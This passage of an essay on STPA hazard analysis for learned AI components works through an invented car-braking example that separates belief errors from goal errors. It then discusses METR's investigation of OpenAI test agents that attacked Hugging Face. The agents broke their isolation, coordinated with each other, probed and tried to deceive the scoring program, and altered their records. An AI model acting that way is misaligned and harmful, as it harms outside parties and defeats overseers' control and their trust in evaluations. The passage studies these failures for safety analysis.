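That company could keep the worst-case assumption when it designs safeguards and still look for reasons behind the agent's actions, starting with the eagerness scenario. Suppose training gives the agent 10 points for completing a task and none for stopping when told. The agent then scores higher by stopping only if ignoring the command carries a penalty of more than 10 points. An engineer could check whether the reward includes such a penalty and whether the training tasks included any stop commands.

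## Testing the modeling choices on one fault and on later incidents

The published studies examine such different systems that it is hard to tell whether a study found a goal error because of how it diagrammed the learned component or because of the system itself. An invented example can keep the fault fixed and change only the diagram.

### One unsafe action with two causes

Suppose a car has a learned emergency brake. It estimates the risk of a collision if the car doesn't brake, and multiplies that risk by a collision weight, which represents how bad a collision would be. The result is the expected cost of a collision. Braking has a cost of its own, 0.5, for discomfort and the chance that another vehicle hits the car from behind. The car brakes when

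collision weight × estimated risk > 0.5

The designers want a weight of 10,000. A pedestrian steps toward the road, and the true risk of hitting them is 0.004. The table compares the intended brake with two faulty ones.

| Brake | Collision weight | Estimated risk | Expected collision cost | Does it brake? | Would it brake with perfect perception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 10,000 | 0.004 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
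| Variant A | 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Variant B | 100 | 0.004 | 0.4 | No | No |

The unsafe control action in both variants is that the car does not brake when a pedestrian is about to enter its path. Variant A is a belief error because the brake badly underestimates the risk. Variant B is a goal error because the brake learned from a collision penalty of 100, which the developers set for training. A better camera would fix Variant A but not Variant B, which would need a penalty above 125 to brake for this pedestrian.

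In a real network, engineers couldn't read off the weight and the estimate as separate numbers. They also couldn't distinguish them with tests that recorded only whether the car braked, because that decision depends only on their product. If Variant A underestimated every risk by the same factor of 200, it would behave exactly like a brake with perfect estimates and a collision weight of 50.

To tell the two variants apart, engineers would need a second decision that uses the estimate but not the weight. Suppose the car also warns the driver whenever it estimates a risk above 0.001. In front of the same pedestrian, Variant A would stay silent and Variant B would sound the warning without braking. This test works only if the warning and the brake rely on the same estimate.

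Perception errors and goal errors can also cancel out. If a brake with a weight of 100 overestimated the pedestrian risk as 0.008, its weighted collision risk would be 0.8 and it would brake. Correcting its perception would lower the weighted risk to 0.4, and it would no longer brake. A team that improved the camera could therefore make the car more dangerous, because the perception error had been offsetting the goal error.

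### What each diagram would record

The table shows what an analyst would probably write down as the cause under each of the five modeling choices.

| How the analyst models the brake | Cause recorded for Variant A | Cause recorded for Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| As an opaque controller | The brake does not respond in this situation | The brake does not respond in this situation |
| As a controller with an explicit process model | It has a false belief about the collision risk | None, unless the analyst asks why it would not brake with correct beliefs |
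| As the product of a training loop | Developers trained or tested it on too few pedestrians of this kind | Developers supplied a reward function with too small a collision penalty |
| As the controlled process | Overseers wrongly believe it can recognize the risk | Overseers wrongly believe it gives collisions enough weight |
| As an agent whose intent is assumed from outside | No safeguard steps in when it fails to brake | No safeguard steps in when it fails to brake |

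With the opaque controller, the obvious response is to retrain the brake on more scenes with pedestrians. This could well fix Variant A, but it would reinforce the fault in Variant B if the reward stayed the same, because not braking loses an average of 0.4 points and braking loses 0.5.

With an explicit process model, the result for Variant B depends on where the analyst lists the collision weight. The *STPA Handbook* counts a controller's tuning constants as beliefs, so an analyst could put the weight in the process model and record Variant B as a false belief about how bad collisions are. That is an odd way to describe a wrong priority, but somebody would at least check the number. If the analyst followed Rismani and colleagues and treated the reward model as the control algorithm, a reviewer would see the weight of 100 there and could object to it. But the reviewer would miss a brake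 that was trained with a weight of 10,000 and still learned to act as if it were 100.

The training loop distinguishes the variants most clearly because each variant traces back to a different decision by the developers. The explanation is more certain for Variant B, where one number accounts for the fault. In Variant A, many decisions could have caused the poor estimate, including the choice of sensors, the network's design and the training scenes.

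If the brake is the controlled process, the analyst can distinguish the two variants only by recording the overseers' beliefs about its priorities separately from their beliefs about its abilities. An entry such as "the overseers think the brake is safe" would apply to both variants without explaining either.

An analyst who assumes the intent from outside learns nothing about the cause, but this choice may protect the pedestrian best. A second, independent brake that acts only on distance would stop the car in both variants.

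The example is artificial because each variant contains exactly one error and the analyst knows what it is. It can show what a diagram can represent, but not what analysts would find if they had to work out the cause themselves.

### How much the analyst and the method matter

To find that out, researchers would need to have several analysts independently apply the same method to the same system, then compare the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios they identified. Diemert and Weber describe this as a test of repeatability. They considered it beyond the scope of their work on self-adaptive systems, but they made some relevant observations.

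They found that the control structure varies with the analyst's perspective, and this variation has a large effect because the rest of an STPA depends on the control structure. They had originally written steps for deriving the structure to justify their own reference diagram. Applying the steps to examples helped them organize their thinking and often led them to confirm details in the source documents. They also expect their list of required questions to ensure that every analyst considers a minimum set of unsafe actions and causes. This should increase agreement, but only about the items on the list. Their list includes the question about outdated or conflicting goals, so it would help with some goal errors.

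Carlucci and his co-authors expect similar variation. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they write that different analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. Choosing the losses, the boundary and the controllers takes judgment, as does grouping the loss scenarios. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which they say can open judgments to inspection but can't remove them. They present their results as "one defensible application" of each method.

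The second copy of the language model only grouped what the first had generated, so it wasn't an independent check. It would have had few goal errors to group if the first copy rarely proposed them.

The study does, however, contain an unplanned comparison. Besides STPA, the team applied System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to the same generic AI company. STECA looks for gaps in a document that describes how an organization intends to operate. AI companies don't publish such a document, so the team wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports, descriptions of released models and legislation. The resulting control structure looks very different from the one they drew for STPA:

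| | STECA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 15 (five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure, six human roles) | 3 |
| The coding agent | A controlled process, in three kinds of use | A controller of the codebase, and a controlled process for the people above it |
| Results | About 50 points about completeness and consistency | 22 unsafe control actions and 35 general loss scenarios |
| Example | Public documents name nobody with the authority to pause or restrict the model | The oversight team shuts the agent down too late |

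The same people, working largely from the same public material, therefore drew the agent as a controlled process in the STECA diagram and as a controller in the STPA diagram. Only the STPA diagram led them to a scenario about the agent's goals, the one about eagerness. This fits the idea that drawing a component as a controller encourages questions about its goals, but the evidence is weak because the methods serve different purposes. STECA is meant to find missing responsibilities in an organization, and it probably wouldn't have explained the agent's behavior however the team had drawn the agent.

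*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis, the latter of which works through the ways each component can fail. Twenty-one bachelor's and master's students applied the methods to a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA covered a wider range of software safety requirements than the other methods, but it took longer for analysts with little or no experience.

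This experiment is better evidence than a method's developers rating their own example, although 21 students are a small group and may not work as professional analysts do. It compared STPA with other methods on conventional control systems, so it does not show which of the several ways to represent a learned component within STPA is best.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes three ways for human experts to work with ChatGPT on an STPA of one system, an automatic emergency brake. In the first, the experts give ChatGPT only brief instructions that name the system and the method. In the second, they take it through the steps one at a time but receive nothing back until it delivers the complete analysis at the end. In the third, the experts and ChatGPT respond to each other repeatedly. The criteria for comparing the three include how comprehensive the hazards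 and causes are, how much skill and time the work takes, and how difficult it is.

Researchers could use the same design to compare ways of drawing the brake, but they would need a criterion other than the number of safety requirements, which the student experiment counted. An analysis could look comprehensive because it listed 50 ways to misjudge a pedestrian, yet omit the collision weight.

Rismani and colleagues came close to testing PHASE with several users. Four people tried an early draft of the guideline, and their feedback helped make its wording clearer. The lead author carried out the case-study analyses, and the co-authors and subject experts checked them, so the case studies don't show how much a second analyst's results would have differed.

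Researchers could test the modeling choices directly by hiding Variant A or Variant B in a simulated car, giving teams of analysts different diagrams to start from, and counting how many teams identify the right kind of error. If 80% of teams with one diagram could find the low collision weight, against 40% with another, the experiment would need about 23 teams per diagram to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The need for so many trained analysts may be one reason researchers so often rely on worked examples.

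### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after

Real incidents that happen after a hazard list is published provide a different kind of check, because the analysts could not have fitted the list to them. Carlucci and colleagues published their hazard list in June 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The best account of the agents' reasons is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

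OpenAI had given the agents security tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. Each agent had to break into a practice target using one specified weakness, without contact with other agents. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could have completed as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets have this problem.

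METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified their apparent motives. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or gain access to the program that scored the tasks | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore whatever was available | 44 |
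| Carry out an assignment from another agent, or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the practice target | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The agents generally understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. In the sample of records METR checked for this, many acknowledged it in their reasoning, and none concluded that the attack was part of the assignment. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and others were taking part.

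The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without using the specified weakness. They also wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers.

The incident therefore contains both kinds of error. The agents' false belief about the scoring program explains why they wanted to investigate it and why Hugging Face looked useful. Their willingness to put a passing score ahead of the limits of the task was a goal error. Correcting the false belief would have removed the main reason most of the agents had for the attack, but they could still have cheated on the test, so an engineer who treated the incident purely as a misunderstanding would have left that behavior in place.

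Neither METR nor Carlucci and colleagues compare the attack with the hazard list, so these matches are an inference. Three of the eight hazards fit fairly well. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but the safeguards didn't match their abilities. The agents worked together for several days, which suggests that they acted faster than their overseers could notice and intervene. They also tried to influence their own evaluation by looking for ways to deceive the scoring program and alter their records. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the records, all of them small tests.

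These matches are weak evidence, because the hazards are so broad that some would fit almost any serious incident with an AI agent. Carlucci and colleagues were also describing an agent that writes a company's software, which is a different setting from a security test.

One of the six unsafe control actions the team listed for the agent is running commands that exceed the scope of its task, which describes the attack well. But the team linked this action only to misreading the task's scope and to using information from the wrong context. Both explanations suggest that a better-informed agent would have stayed within its limits, whereas the agents METR studied often knew they had crossed them.

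The scenario about eagerness to finish a task comes much closer to something like the right motive. The team had also listed the right action, but they had linked this scenario only to other actions. A company that relied on the linked scenarios might respond by stating the task's limits more clearly, but in this case the instructions had already told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another approach.

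The team's diagram also contains only one coding agent, so it has no arrow for one agent's influence on another. In the attack, some agents had become controllers of others, in STPA's terms. An analyst who drew two agents and an arrow between them would have had to consider what happens when one gives the other an unsafe assignment. The document the team wrote for STECA does list, among the risks that developers already recognize, the possibility that agents will communicate to get around restrictions on each of them.

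METR's evidence about motives also has limits. The investigators used AI agents to classify the records and did not have time to check the motive classifications carefully. The model that did most of this analysis was one of the two known to have taken part in the attack. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully show why it acts.

The incident also provides little evidence so far about modeling the training process, because the investigation did not cover how training produced the behavior. METR does report two leads. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May, and one researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An analyst who drew the training loop would want to know whether the training tasks included impossible ones, and whether agents that cheated on them were rewarded.

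### The dispute over adapting STPA

Researchers disagree about how much STPA must change to handle learned components. Rismani and colleagues conclude that its main concepts and steps "readily apply, albeit with a few adaptations". Carlucci and colleagues say they could use the default STPA method. They also applied the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, but had to change its assumption about how consistently technology behaves, because AI agents behave less consistently.

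DeepSTPA, presented in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, and RL-STPA instead rebuild the central diagram. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team examined. STPA already handles people, organizations and ordinary software well, but the teams behind these two methods were looking for failures in the trained network itself.

Some reasons for rebuilding the diagram are unrelated to goals. For example, RL-STPA's subtasks suit a drone that doesn't issue separate commands, even if its reward is perfect.

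The braking example gives less reason for a full reconstruction when the error is in the goal. DeepSTPA's analysis of the network's layers could help explain the poor risk estimate in Variant A, but an ordinary STPA that included the developers could also find the low collision weight in Variant B. RL-STPA's tests could expose both failures without distinguishing the poor estimate from the low weight. An analyst could ask whether 100 is a sensible penalty for a collision without the extra detail from either method.

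The claim that STPA needs little adaptation also has a weakness. Carlucci and colleagues showed that they could complete the standard steps, but not that these steps led them to the important causes. They identified the action of exceeding a task's scope but attributed it only to a misunderstanding.

They had even used Thomas's four classes of scenario. But misunderstanding the task already counts as unsafe controller behavior (Class 1), because an agent can misinterpret accurate instructions. To find the motive that METR found, they would have needed to ask the narrower question of why an agent that understood the task and knew the action was out of bounds would still take it. Asking this for each of the agent's six unsafe control actions would have added six scenarios to the roughly 250 they already had.
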